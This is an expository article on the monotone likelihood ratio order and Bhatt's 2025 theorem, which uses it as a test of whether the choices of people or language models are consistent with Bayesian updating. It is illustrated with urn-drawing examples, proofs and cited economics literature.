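# The monotone likelihood ratio as a behavioural test of how language models respond to evidence

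## What does it mean for choices to be ordered by likelihood ratio?

The monotone likelihood ratio (MLR) order ranks probability distributions from lower to higher. One distribution ranks above another if, for any two outcomes, the odds of the larger against the smaller are at least as high as under the other distribution. Statisticians developed the theory in the 1950s for decisions based on noisy data, and economists took it up in the 1980s to define precisely what makes news good. Both fields have mostly used the order as an assumption about evidence, but it can also serve as a test of behaviour. Bhatt (2025), in *Uncertainty, Single Crossing Property, and Stochastic Choice Data*, proved that, under certain conditions on payoffs and evidence, a chooser who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule will make choices that are in MLR order. Bhatt also proved that any choices in this order could have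 come from such a chooser. An observer can check for the order without knowing what the chooser believes, wants or has seen.

This is why the test is of interest for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers want to know whether these models respond to evidence roughly as a Bayesian would. Anyone can count a model's choices, whereas asking how confident it is settles little, since the reply is more generated text, and looking inside the network for something like a belief is difficult.

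### States, signals and actions

Suppose an experimenter has two urns. The low urn holds 3 red balls and 7 blue ones, and the high urn holds 6 red and 4 blue. The experimenter picks an urn by tossing a coin, draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and reports the two colours to someone who cannot see which urn the balls came from.

The urn is the *state*, a fact about the world that the experimenter observes and the chooser does not. The colours are the *signals* the chooser receives as evidence, and their probabilities depend on the state. The *information structure* lists the probability of each signal in each state. The chooser then takes one of three *actions*: betting on the low urn, declining to bet, or betting on the high urn. The test requires both states and actions to be ordered, and here both run from low to high.

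Bayes' rule is the rule of probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of one state against another before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is in one state than in the other. A red ball has probability 0.6 under the high urn and 0.3 under the low one, so its likelihood ratio is 2. If a fair coin chose the urn, the prior odds are 1 to 1, and one red ball moves them to 2 to 1 in favour of the high urn, a probability of two thirds. If the coin had favoured the low urn by 3 to 1, the same ball would have moved the odds of the high urn from 1 to 3 to 2 to 3, a probability of 40 per cent. The ball doubles the odds in both cases.

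Because each ball goes back before the next draw, the likelihood ratios of separate draws multiply. Two draws can show no red balls, one or two:

| Red balls in two draws | Probability, low urn | Probability, high urn | Likelihood ratio, high to low | Probability of the high urn afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 1.14 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 4.00 | 0.80 |

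The likelihood ratio rises with the number of red balls. This property is called the monotone likelihood ratio, and it is why more red balls are stronger evidence for the high urn.

Suppose the chooser bets low after seeing no red balls, declines after one, and bets high after two. Over many rounds, the shares of low bets, declines and high bets will be 0.49, 0.42 and 0.09 with the low urn, and 0.16, 0.48 and 0.36 with the high urn. These two lists are *state-conditional choice data*, which give the share of occasions on which the chooser took each action in each state. The actions have the same likelihood-ratio order as the evidence. An observer who knew only which urn was in play and which action followed would find that order without knowing about the balls.

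A language model can supply data of the same form. It generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from probabilities that the network computes. Sending the same prompt many times can therefore produce different answers, and the tally of those answers is a distribution over actions. The definition below requires only a tally for each state.

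### The definition

Write q(a|s) for the share of occasions on which the chooser takes action a when the state is s. The data are in MLR order if, for every action a′ above a and every state s′ above s,

q(a′|s′) q(a|s) ≥ q(a′|s) q(a|s′)

When none of the shares is zero, we can divide both sides by q(a|s) q(a|s′), and the condition becomes that the odds of the higher action against the lower one are at least as great in the higher state as in the lower state. For the urn chooser, the odds of declining against betting low are 0.42 to 0.49 (slightly below even) with the low urn and 0.48 to 0.16 (3 to 1) with the high urn.

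The condition depends only on the order of the actions and the order of the states, so nobody has to decide how much higher a high bet is than no bet. The inequality is weak, so two identical distributions satisfy it.

The number of pairs grows quickly as actions are added, so a shortcut is to compare only neighbouring actions. The odds between two distant actions are the product of the odds between the neighbours that separate them, so if every neighbouring pair passes, every pair does. The agricultural economists Roosen and Hennessy (2003), in *Testing for the Monotone Likelihood Ratio Assumption*, define the order by comparing neighbours in this way, for any division of the outcomes into intervals. With a fixed list of actions, the shortcut can fail when some action never occurs. Suppose a chooser never declines, and splits 50–50 between the low and high bets when the urn is low but 60–40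 in favour of the low bet when the urn is high. The bets move the wrong way, but each comparison of neighbours involves declining, so it comes out as zero against zero. Only the direct comparison of the high bet with the low bet exposes the failure, because 0.4 × 0.5 is smaller than 0.5 × 0.6. This could easily happen with a language model that never picks one of the answers on offer.

Comparing only the lowest and highest states can also hide violations between neighbouring states. In an example adapted from the Duke University *Micro Lecture Notes* (2021), a chooser gives 30 answers per state. It takes the low, middle and high actions 10, 10 and 10 times in the lowest state, 7, 13 and 10 times in the middle state, and 7, 10 and 13 times in the highest. From the lowest state to the highest, the odds of the higher action against the lower one rise for every pair of actions. But each step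 between neighbouring states violates the ordering. From the lowest state to the middle one, the odds of the high action against the middle one drop from 10:10 to 10:13. From the middle state to the highest, the odds of the middle action against the low one drop from 13:7 to 10:7.

### Weaker senses of "higher"

Testing only whether a chooser's average action rises with the state would miss a lot, as three imaginary models show. The models behave alike when the urn is low but differ from one another when it is high. In the average, the low bet counts as 1, no bet as 2 and the high bet as 3.

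| | Low bet | No bet | High bet | Average action | Chance of no bet or higher | Odds, no bet to low bet | Odds, high bet to no bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three models, low urn | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Model A, high urn | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 2.30 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| Model B, high urn | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Model C, high urn | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 1.85 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 8.00 |

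The average score rises for every model, but Model C's rise depends on how the three actions are scored. When the urn is high, Model C makes more high bets but also more low bets. If the actions are scored 1, 2.9 and 3, which keeps their order, its average falls from 1.97 when the urn is low to about 1.90 when it is high.

*First-order stochastic dominance* rules out such cases. It holds when, for every action, the chance of choosing that action or a higher one never falls as the state rises. The *Micro Lecture Notes* give the standard equivalence, that one distribution dominates another exactly when its average is at least as high under every scoring that respects the order. Model C fails because its chance of declining or betting high falls from 0.50 to 0.45. Model B passes because that chance rises from 0.50 to 0.60, and its chance of betting high rises from 0.20 to 0.40.

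Model B nevertheless fails the MLR test, because its odds of declining rather than betting low fall from 0.6 to 0.5. High bets replaced some refusals and some low bets, as one would hope, but refusals fell by a third and low bets by only a fifth. Suppose that Model B acts on the strength of its evidence, betting low on the weakest signals for the high urn and declining on middling ones. Middling signals become more common relative to weak ones when the urn is high, just as drawing one red ball becomes more common relative to drawing none in the two-draw table. Refusals should therefore have fallen by a smaller proportion than low bets.

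The failure also appears if we discard every occasion on which the model bet high. Refusals make up 37.5 per cent of the remaining choices when the urn is low and 33.3 per cent when it is high, so the model has moved down within this smaller set. MLR order rules this out. The *Micro Lecture Notes* prove that, for distributions with smooth and positive densities, MLR order is equivalent to first-order dominance within every interval of outcomes as well as overall. First-order dominance over the whole range alone allows a chooser to move the wrong way within part of it if a large enough movement elsewhere makes up for it.

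MLR order implies dominance. To prove this, we can pick any cut-off in the list of actions and add up the cross-product inequalities for every pair with one action above the cut-off and one below. If H and H′ are the chances of choosing an action above the cut-off in the low and the high state, the sum is H′(1 − H) ≥ H(1 − H′), which simplifies to H′ ≥ H.

With only two actions, there is one cut-off and one pair of actions to check, so dominance and the MLR order coincide. Bhatt notes this for a case with two states and two actions, and attributes it to there being two states. But the number of actions is the reason, since Model B's data also have two states and the conditions differ there. An experimenter who lets a language model answer only yes or no is therefore testing only for dominance, which here means that "yes" never becomes less likely as the state rises. The MLR order is stricter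 than dominance only when there are at least three possible answers.

### Where the idea comes from

The general theory comes from mathematical statistics, where Karlin and Rubin (1956), in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*, considered a statistician who sees one number and must choose an action. Earlier researchers had partial results for particular families of distributions. One, for choosing between two hypotheses, was that a good procedure accepts one below some threshold and the other above it. Karlin and Rubin unified such results and extended them to all distributions with a monotone likelihood ratio, including the normal, the binomial and the Poisson. For a finite list of actions, and under conditions on the losses, they showed that the statistician can do just as well using only monotone rules, in which a higher observation never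 leads to a lower action.

Paul Milgrom brought the property into the economics of information in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). He complained that economists had no way to model good news, and so could not prove even that good news about a firm raises its share price. He defined one signal as more favourable than another if, from any prior that leaves some doubt, it leads to a posterior that is higher in the sense of first-order dominance. He then proved that this holds exactly when the more favourable signal has the larger likelihood ratio of higher to lower state for every pair of states. One direction follows from Bayes' rule in odds form. If the prior puts equal weight on just two states, the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio, so a signal with a smaller ratio cannot be better news under that prior. To prove the other direction, Milgrom adds up the inequalities on either side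 of a cut-off, much as in the proof that MLR order implies dominance.

The same paper gives an example of why first-order dominance is too weak for the purpose. A worker's effort lies between 0 and 0.9, and the firm's profit is that effort plus luck, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance. More effort means more profit whatever the luck, so the distribution of profit under higher effort first-order dominates the distribution under lower effort. But a profit of 1.0 can only come from no effort and good luck, while a profit of 0.1 can only come from an effort of 0.1 and bad luck. The larger profit is therefore evidence of less effort, and an employer could sensibly pay less for it. If the profit distributions were MLR-ordered by effort, a larger profit could not be evidence of less effort.

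The assumption became standard. In 2003 Roosen and Hennessy listed uses of it in the theory of portfolios, auctions, employment contracts and the financing of firms, but had found no empirical test of whether it was plausible. They developed a test and found strong support for the assumption in data on how corn yields respond to nitrogen fertiliser, but only limited support in bids from experimental auctions.

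A separate line of work dealt with payoffs. Shannon and Milgrom (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, derived a necessary and sufficient condition for the best solutions of an optimisation problem to move in one direction as a parameter changes. Economists cite the paper for single crossing, the condition that if a higher action is better than a lower one in some state, it is also better in every higher state. Statisticians had studied the likelihood ratio property nearly four decades before that paper. Athey (2002), in *Monotone Comparative Statics Under Uncertainty*, combines the two ideas for a chooser who does not observe the state. If payoffs satisfy single crossing and the evidence is MLR-ordered, higher signals lead to higher actions.

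These results all predict behaviour from known payoffs and known evidence. Bhatt works in the opposite direction, from choices alone to what the chooser wants and knows, in the tradition economists call *revealed preference*. A shopper who takes an apple over a pear, a pear over a plum and a plum over an apple cannot be following any fixed strict ranking of the three, and an observer can establish this without asking about taste. Classical work of this kind mostly concerns purchases of goods and assets. When the chooser is also uncertain about the state, the observer faces two unknowns, the payoffs and the evidence, because a chooser who seldom bets on the high urn may have poor evidence or more to lose from a wrong bet. Bhatt leaves both unknown. The analyst has the ordered lists of states and actions, the prior probability of each state and the choice data, and asks whether *some* payoffs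 and *some* information structure would make a Bayesian maximiser produce exactly these data. If so, the data are *rationalizable*.

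## When must a Bayesian's choices be ordered this way?

Updating by Bayes' rule does not guarantee that choices will be in MLR order. A Bayesian who is paid for naming the wrong urn will bet low when the evidence points to the high urn, so high bets will be rarer when the urn is high. Even with ordinary payoffs, choices can be out of order if the evidence is not itself in MLR order. Bhatt's theorem therefore concerns Bayesians whose payoffs satisfy single crossing and whose evidence is in MLR order.

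### Single crossing payoffs

Write u(a, s) for the payoff of action a in state s. For two actions, a′ above a, the difference D(s) = u(a′, s) − u(a, s) is the gain from taking the higher one. Payoffs satisfy *single crossing* if, for every such pair of actions and every state s′ above s,

D(s) ≥ 0 implies D(s′) ≥ 0, and D(s) > 0 implies D(s′) > 0

As the state rises, the gain can turn from negative to positive but cannot turn back, so a graph of it crosses zero at most once. Only the sign matters, so the gain may shrink from one state to the next provided it stays positive. Economists find the condition natural for a firm deciding whether to enter a market, since entry that is profitable stays profitable when conditions in the market improve. Lazzati, Quah and Shirai (2023) use it this way for airlines in *An ordinal approach to the empirical analysis of games*.

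The urn bets satisfy this condition under ordinary stakes. Suppose a correct bet wins 1, a wrong bet loses 2, and declining pays nothing. Switching from betting low to declining changes the payoff by −1 if the urn is low and by +2 if it is high. Switching from declining to betting high changes the payoff by −2 if the urn is low and by +1 if it is high. Both switches therefore reduce the payoff when the urn is low and increase it when the urn is high.

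If the chooser can see the state, single crossing is enough for the best action to rise with the state. This is Milgrom and Shannon's theorem for a single ordered list of actions. *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"* (Amir and Rietzke, 2025) restates the converse: if the best actions rise with the state whichever subset of the actions is on offer, the payoffs must satisfy single crossing. The converse holds because the subsets include every pair of actions, and the choice from each pair depends on the sign of D(s).

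### Why higher signals lead to higher actions

The chooser in Bhatt's theorem cannot see the state, so must average D(s) over the states, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Athey showed that when D(s) crosses zero only once and the evidence is in MLR order, if the higher of two actions is at least as good on average after some signal, it is also at least as good after any higher signal. Without MLR order, a single crossing does not guarantee this.

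The argument turns on one state. Take a signal x and a higher signal x′, and suppose that the average gain from the higher action is zero or more after x. Then D(s) must be zero or more in at least one state. Let t be the lowest such state. Below t the higher action loses, and above t single crossing ensures that it does not lose. Now replace x with x′. Apart from a rescaling that affects all states equally, this multiplies the weight on each state s by

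p(x′|s) / p(x|s)

where p(x|s) is the probability of signal x in state s. Under the MLR order this factor never falls as s rises. The states below t, where the losses are, therefore have their weights multiplied by no more than the factor for t, while the states above t have theirs multiplied by no less. The gains grow at least as much as the losses, in proportion, and the average remains zero or more.

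If the evidence is not in MLR order, Athey's results imply, as Bhatt points out, that a higher signal leads to a lower action under some single crossing payoffs. The following example has three equally likely states and two signals.

| | Low state | Middle state | High state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the high signal | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Gain from the higher action | −4 | 4 | 1 |
| Belief after the low signal | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
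| Belief after the high signal | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 |

The gain from the higher action crosses zero once. It averages 0.93 after the low signal and −0.27 after the high one, so a Bayesian takes the higher action only after the low signal. This happens because the high signal moves probability out of the middle state, where the gain is largest. The high signal is still good news in the weaker sense of first-order dominance, since the chance of at least the middle state is two thirds after either signal and the chance of the high state rises from 0.13 to 0.53. But the likelihood ratio of the high signal to the low one falls from the low state to the middle state before it rises again, which the MLR order excludes.

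### Bhatt's theorem

Theorem 1 in the September 2025 version of Bhatt's paper runs in both directions:

State-conditional choice data can come from a Bayesian with single-crossing payoffs and MLR-ordered evidence if and only if the data are in MLR order.

Every action this Bayesian takes must have the highest expected payoff at the time, but it may randomise between actions that are equally good.

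The theorem treats the shares as known exactly, as they would be after infinitely many observations. The MLR inequality does not contain the prior, so the same data give the same test result under every prior that assigns each state positive probability.

### From a Bayesian to ordered choices

The first half of the proof shows that such a Bayesian always produces ordered data. The urns again provide an example, with a fair coin, the stakes given above and three draws instead of two. Betting high is worthwhile when the probability of the high urn exceeds two thirds, and betting low when that probability is below one third.

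| Red balls in three draws | Probability, low urn | Probability, high urn | Probability of the high urn afterwards | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.343 | 0.064 | 0.16 | Bet low |
| 1 | 0.441 | 0.288 | 0.40 | Decline |
| 2 | 0.189 | 0.432 | 0.70 | Bet high |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.216 | 0.89 | Bet high |

By Athey's result, higher signals lead to higher actions, so the signals fall into consecutive blocks, one for each action. The observer sees only how often each action is taken, which is the total probability of the signals in its block. The share of high bets is 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216 with the low urn and 0.432 + 0.216 = 0.648 with the high urn.

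It remains to show that the totals inherit the order of the signals. For high bets against refusals, the MLR inequality is

0.648 × 0.441 ≥ 0.216 × 0.288

Each side splits into two products, one for each signal that leads to a high bet. Two red balls contribute 0.432 × 0.441 = 0.191 on the left and 0.189 × 0.288 = 0.054 on the right. Three red balls contribute 0.216 × 0.441 = 0.095 on the left and 0.027 × 0.288 = 0.008 on the right. The left product is larger in both cases because two or three red balls are stronger evidence for the high urn than one is. The left sum must therefore also be larger, at 0.286 against 0.062.

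The general proof is the same calculation with letters. Suppose a′ is above a and s′ is above s. Multiplying out q(a′|s′) q(a|s) gives a sum of terms p(x′|s′) p(x|s), one for every pairing of a signal x′ that leads to a′ with a signal x that leads to a. Multiplying out q(a′|s) q(a|s′) gives a sum of terms p(x′|s) p(x|s′) over the same pairings. In each pairing x′ is the higher signal, so by the MLR order of the evidence, each term of the first sum is at least as large as the corresponding term of the second.

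The argument depends on the blocks not overlapping. If a signal that leads to the higher action were lower than one that leads to the lower action, that pair would work against the ordering.

### From ordered choices to a Bayesian

The second half of the proof starts from the data and constructs a chooser that fits them. An observer who cannot see the signals can invent them, most simply by assigning one to each action. The signal for action a has probability q(a|s) in state s, and the chooser takes a whenever that signal arrives. The chooser's action shares therefore match the data, and if the data are in MLR order, so are the signals.

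Bayes' rule gives the belief behind each action. If μ(s) is the prior probability of state s, the posterior after the signal for a is

μ(s) q(a|s) / Σ μ(r) q(a|r)

where the sum runs over all states r. For the three-draw data, the probability of the high urn is 0.16 behind a low bet, 0.40 behind a refusal and 0.75 behind a high bet. The original chooser had four signals and this one has three, with two and three red balls rolled together. The data cannot separate them, because both led to the same bet. When two actions have exactly the same posterior, Bhatt merges their signals and lets the chooser randomise between them.

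What is still missing is a set of payoffs that would make each action the best response to the belief behind it. For this Bhatt relies on Caplin and Martin (2015), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, who had already characterised the behaviour of Bayesian maximisers in general, with no ordering of states or actions. They proved that state-conditional choice data can come from a Bayesian maximiser exactly when some payoffs satisfy a condition called *no improving action switches* (NIAS). For every action a that the chooser takes and every alternative b,

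Σ μ(s) q(a|s) u(a, s) ≥ Σ μ(s) q(a|s) u(b, s)

where both sums run over the states. The left side is what the chooser earned, on average, from the occasions on which it took a. The right side is what it would have earned by taking b on all of those occasions instead. Dividing both sides by the overall frequency of a turns them into expected payoffs under the posterior behind a, so the inequality states that a was the best response to that belief.

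The switch has to apply to every choice of a because the observer cannot tell one occasion of choosing a from another. A chooser who picked the best action after each signal could not gain from such a switch, so every Bayesian maximiser satisfies NIAS whatever its signals were. The proof of the converse uses the one-signal-per-action construction, which Bhatt took from Caplin and Martin.

*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses a task by Dean and Neligh in which people looked at 100 red and blue balls and judged whether 49 or 51 were red. The two cases were equally likely, and in one version a correct answer earned five points, each worth a one per cent chance of a cash prize. People answered "49" correctly in 37 per cent of all rounds and wrongly in 20 per cent. They answered "51" correctly in 30 per cent and wrongly in 13 per cent. The "49"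 answers earned 0.37 × 5 = 1.85 points per round. Changing them all to "51" would have earned 0.20 × 5 = 1.00. Changing all the "51" answers to "49" would have cut their earnings from 1.50 to 0.65. Neither switch helps, so NIAS holds, although people were wrong in a third of the rounds. NIAS requires only that people make the best use of what they saw, however poorly they saw it.

Here the experimenters set the payoffs, but in Bhatt's problem nobody knows them. When payoffs are unknown, any choices can be explained trivially by supposing that the chooser is indifferent between all outcomes, because equal payoffs make every NIAS inequality hold as an equality. Caplin and Martin (2011), in the working paper that preceded the article under the same title, exclude this explanation by requiring at least one strict inequality. They give an example with two prizes in two positions, where the first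 prize is on the left in 80 per cent of rounds and the chooser picks left half the time, wherever the prizes are. Anyone who preferred the first prize would do better by always picking left, and anyone who preferred the second by always picking right. Only indifference fits these choices, and the strict inequality rules it out. If the first prize is instead equally likely to be on either side, and the chooser finds it 80 per cent of the time, a preference for the first prize explains the data.

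### Finding the payoffs

Bhatt has to find payoffs that satisfy NIAS *and* single crossing. The construction goes up the list of actions one step at a time. For the neighbouring actions k−1 and k, let D(s) be the unknown gain from choosing k over k−1. NIAS becomes

Σ μ(s) q(k|s) D(s) ≥ 0 ≥ Σ μ(s) q(k−1|s) D(s)

so the gain must be zero or more on average when the chooser took the higher action, and zero or less when it took the lower one. Single crossing adds that D(s) is zero or negative below some crossing state t and zero or positive from t upwards.

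These are all linear inequalities in the unknown gains. A *theorem of the alternative*, of which Farkas' lemma is the best-known version, guarantees that such a system either has a solution or contains a contradiction that one can exhibit by adding up the inequalities with suitable positive weights. Bhatt shows that the second possibility would violate the MLR order. The contradiction would require two positive numbers, v and w, such that

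v q(k|s) > w q(k−1|s) in every state below t

v q(k|s) < w q(k−1|s) in every state from t upwards

The odds of k against k−1 would then fall from above w/v in the lower states to below w/v in the higher ones. In MLR-ordered data these odds never fall as the state rises, so no such numbers exist and the system has a solution.

That covers neighbouring actions. The gain from jumping two or more steps is the sum of the gains from the single steps, but a sum of single crossing functions need not be single crossing, a problem Quah and Strulovici studied in 2012. For example, with four states, the middle action's gain over the low one could be −1, 3, 1, 1 and the high action's gain over the middle one could be −1, −1, −2, 1. Each sequence changes sign once, but their sum, −2, 2, −1, 2, changes sign three times, so the high action beats the low one in the second state and loses to it in the third.

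Quah and Strulovici found the condition that prevents this. Where one gain is positive and the other negative, the ratio of the negative gain's size to the positive gain must not increase with the state. In the example, this ratio increases from one third to two. Once Bhatt has fixed the gains for the lower steps, the condition adds more linear inequalities on the next step to the system. The problem arises only with four or more states.

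One detail of the construction needs repair. Bhatt puts the crossing state for each action at the state where that action is most common. In the urn data, declining is most common with the low urn (0.441, against 0.288 with the high urn). The gain from declining over betting low would then have to be zero or positive with both urns, and the NIAS inequality for low bets would force it to be exactly zero. The construction would therefore produce a chooser who is indifferent between declining and betting low. Moving the crossing state for declining up to the high urn avoids this, and the theorem still holds.

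A shorter construction also gives suitable payoffs. We assign each state s a number h(s) that increases with the state. If the data are in MLR order, so are the posteriors behind the actions, so the average of h(s) under these posteriors never falls from one action to the next. For each neighbouring pair of actions, we choose a number c between their averages and let the payoff gain from moving up to the higher action be h(s) − c. Every gain increases with the state, and so does every sum of gains, so each crosses zero at most once. NIAS holds because each c is at most the average for every action above it and at least the average for every action below it. This construction works for any number of states and actions, whereas Bhatt's assumes at least as many actions as states.

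For the urns, let h be 0 for the low urn and 1 for the high one. The averages are then just the posteriors, 0.16, 0.40 and 0.75, and 0.3 and 0.6 will do as the two dividing numbers. If we set the payoff of a low bet to zero throughout, the others follow:

| | Low urn | High urn |
|---|---|---|
| Bet low | 0 | 0 |
| Decline | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Bet high | −0.9 | 1.1 |

These payoffs look nothing like the stakes of the original bets, but a Bayesian with these payoffs would make the same choice after each draw as one with the original stakes. The data show only that the chooser switches from betting low to declining at a probability between 0.16 and 0.40, and from declining to betting high at a probability between 0.40 and 0.75. Under the original stakes, the switches occur at one third and two thirds.

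### Two states and two actions

In the smallest case, with two states and two actions, the test only compares how often the chooser takes the higher action in each state.

One can also see directly which payoffs fit. Suppose that the higher action loses L in the low state and gains G in the high state, relative to the lower action. The chooser should take it when the odds of the high state are above L/G. NIAS then requires

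posterior odds behind the higher action ≥ L/G ≥ posterior odds behind the lower action

and there is room for L/G between the two whenever the higher action is more common in the high state. In the ball-counting task, people answered "51" in 26 per cent of the rounds with 49 red balls and in 60 per cent of the rounds with 51. The odds that there were 51 red balls were 0.30 to 0.13, or 2.3, behind a "51" and 0.20 to 0.37, or 0.54, behind a "49". Any L/G from 0.54 to 2.3 would rationalize the answers. The actual stakes were equal, which makes it 1.

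Bhatt's version of the binary test is slightly stricter because it requires the higher action to be *more* common in the high state than in the low state. If it is equally common in both, the two actions imply the same posterior, and a Bayesian who takes both must be indifferent between them. Such data satisfy the weak form of the MLR order, but the requirement of one strict inequality excludes them.

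Bhatt adds that, in this smallest case, data that pass the strict test cannot come from any other kind of Bayesian. If the higher action were better in the low state and worse in the high one, a Bayesian would take it less often in the high state. So when data fail the test because the higher action is less common in the high state, they could still have come from a Bayesian with these reversed payoffs. A yes-or-no question about a two-valued fact can therefore show in which state a chooser prefers the higher action, but very little about whether it updates by Bayes' rule.

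### Ties

So far the chooser has had a single best action after each signal. Bhatt's theorem is also meant to cover ties, but the first half of the proof can fail when they occur.

Single crossing, as Bhatt defines it, allows two actions to have equal payoffs in every state. The gain D(s) is then always zero, so the first part of the definition holds and the second never applies. A Bayesian can choose between such actions in any way at all. Suppose the high signal has probability 0.2 in the low state and 0.8 in the high state, and the chooser takes the higher action 90 per cent of the time after a low signal and 10 per cent of the time after a high one. The share of the higher action is

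0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 in the low state

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 in the high state

The evidence is in MLR order and every choice is optimal, but the choices are in the reverse order. Bhatt also requires a chosen action to be strictly better than at least one alternative. We can meet this requirement by adding a third action, at the bottom of the list, that always has a lower payoff than the other two and that the chooser never takes.

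The problem arises where the proof pairs up signals. Bhatt relies on the fact that the set of best actions rises with the signal in the *strong set order*. This means that if we take one best action after the low signal and one after the high signal, the larger of the two must also be best after the high signal, and the smaller after the low one. Two identical sets satisfy this condition, so the chooser can still take the higher action after the low signal and the lower action after the high one. In the example, these reversed pairings have a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the correctly ordered pairings have a weight of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

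The remedy is a strict version of single crossing, in which D(s) ≥ 0 implies D(s′) > 0 for every higher state s′. The gain can then be zero in at most one state. Bhatt defines the chooser using "strict" single crossing payoffs, and the theorem is correct if "strict" has this meaning. Amir and Rietzke prove that, under the strict condition, every best action in the lower problem is at or below every best action in the higher problem. Here the lower problem is the choice after a lower signal, and the higher problem is the choice after a higher signal.

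Their result requires the strict condition to hold for average payoffs, and the argument about the state t shows that it does. If the signals are strictly ordered, the factor that multiplies the weights increases with every step up in the state. The gains then grow by a strictly larger proportion than the losses, so an average gain of zero after one signal becomes positive after any higher signal. Two signals can therefore share at most one best action, which is the highest of the best actions after the lower signal and the lowest after the higher one. The chooser may still randomise, but it can no longer produce a wrong-way pairing, in which it takes the higher of two actions after the lower signal and the lower action after the higher signal. Randomising after a single signal doesn't affect the inequality, because it adds the same amount to both sides.

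The requirement that signals be strictly ordered is mild. If two signals have the same likelihood ratios, they lead to the same posterior, and we can count them as one.

The strict condition on payoffs is also stronger than necessary. If the signals are strictly ordered and none of them rules out a state, the argument about t holds for any two actions whose payoffs differ in at least one state. Only exact duplicates cause the problem, and it is easy to include them by accident in a list of answers for a language model. For example, "cannot tell" and "not enough information" could be worth the same to any chooser, and a Bayesian could then divide its answers between them in any pattern. Counting the two as a single action restores the ordering.

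## What does passing or failing the test show?

Bhatt's theorem describes a chooser who updates by Bayes' rule, has single crossing payoffs and receives MLR-ordered evidence. If choices fail the test, at least one of these conditions does not hold, but the failure does not show which. Economists call this a test of a *joint hypothesis*.

### A Bayesian who fails

Bhatt illustrates the problem with three states and three actions. The chooser takes each action with these probabilities:

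| | Low action | Middle action | High action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low state | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Middle state | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| High state | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The data satisfy first-order stochastic dominance. Across the low, middle and high states, the chance of at least the middle action rises from 1/3 to 3/4 to 5/6, and the chance of the high action rises from 1/6 to 1/4 to 2/3. But the data fail the MLR test twice. The odds of the high action against the middle one fall from 1:1 in the low state to 1:2 in the middle state, and the odds of the middle action against the low one fall from 2:1 in the middle state to 1:1 in the high state.

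A Bayesian with single crossing payoffs could still have made these choices. Bhatt gives one set of payoffs that works, and another is easy to check by hand. Suppose the chooser loses one point for each step between the action and the state, so the low action loses nothing in the low state, one point in the middle state and two in the high state. Moving from the low action to the middle one changes the payoff by −1, 1 and 1 in the three states, and moving from the middle action to the high one changes it by −1, −1 and 1. Moving from the low action to the high one changes it by −2, 0 and 2. Each sequence crosses zero once, from negative to positive, so these payoffs are single crossing.

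Suppose also that the states are equally likely and that the chooser receives one of three signals, with the same probabilities as the actions in the table. Bayes' rule gives these beliefs and expected losses:

| Signal | Belief in low, middle and high state | Loss from low action | Loss from middle action | Loss from high action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.62, 0.23, 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 1.46 |
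| Middle | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| High | 0.15, 0.23, 0.62 | 1.46 | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The best action always matches the signal, so the choice data are identical to Bhatt's. The chooser has made no mistake, but the evidence departs from MLR order because in the low state a misleading signal is as likely to point to the high state as to the middle one.

Evidence that violates MLR order can come from ordinary sources. Someone who recognises the right answer most of the time, and whose errors fall evenly on the wrong answers, will always produce such evidence when there are three or more ordered options, because MLR order requires near misses to be relatively more common than distant ones. A language model that has memorised some answers and guesses the rest could produce it too.

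### Some Bayesian fits almost any data

If we drop the conditions on payoffs and evidence, hardly any choices are incompatible with Bayes' rule. To see this, take the posterior γ_a behind each action a, which we can calculate from the prior and the choice data as before. Then suppose that the payoffs are

u(a, s) = 2γ_a(s) − Σ γ_a(r)²

where the sum runs over all states r. This is the *quadratic scoring rule*, a standard way of paying forecasters so that honest forecasts pay best. For a chooser whose belief is γ_a, the expected payoff of any action b is

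Σ γ_a(r)² − Σ (γ_a(r) − γ_b(r))²

The second sum is zero when b is a itself and positive when b has a different posterior, so a is a best choice. Every NIAS inequality therefore holds, and some hold strictly as long as two actions have different posteriors. (Actions that the chooser never takes can have a very low payoff in every state.)

Bhatt writes that it is not known whether the NIAS inequalities have a solution in general. When the analyst is free to choose the payoffs, this construction provides a solution for any data in which the choices vary with the state. A failed MLR test therefore cannot refute Bayesian updating on its own. It can do so only if the conditions on payoffs and evidence hold, so an experimenter who wants to learn about updating has to make sure of those conditions by other means.

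### Other ways for a Bayesian to fail

Listing the actions in the wrong order can break the payoff condition. Suppose that, in the two-draw urn example, an experimenter ranks refusal as the highest action, above both bets. The odds of refusing against betting high are 0.42 to 0.09 (4.7 to 1) with the low urn and 0.48 to 0.36 (1.3 to 1) with the high urn, so the data now fail the test. The payoffs are no longer single crossing under this order, because refusing is better than betting high when the urn is low and worse when it is high. "I don't know" has no obvious place in a list of answers, and the result can depend on where the experimenter puts it.

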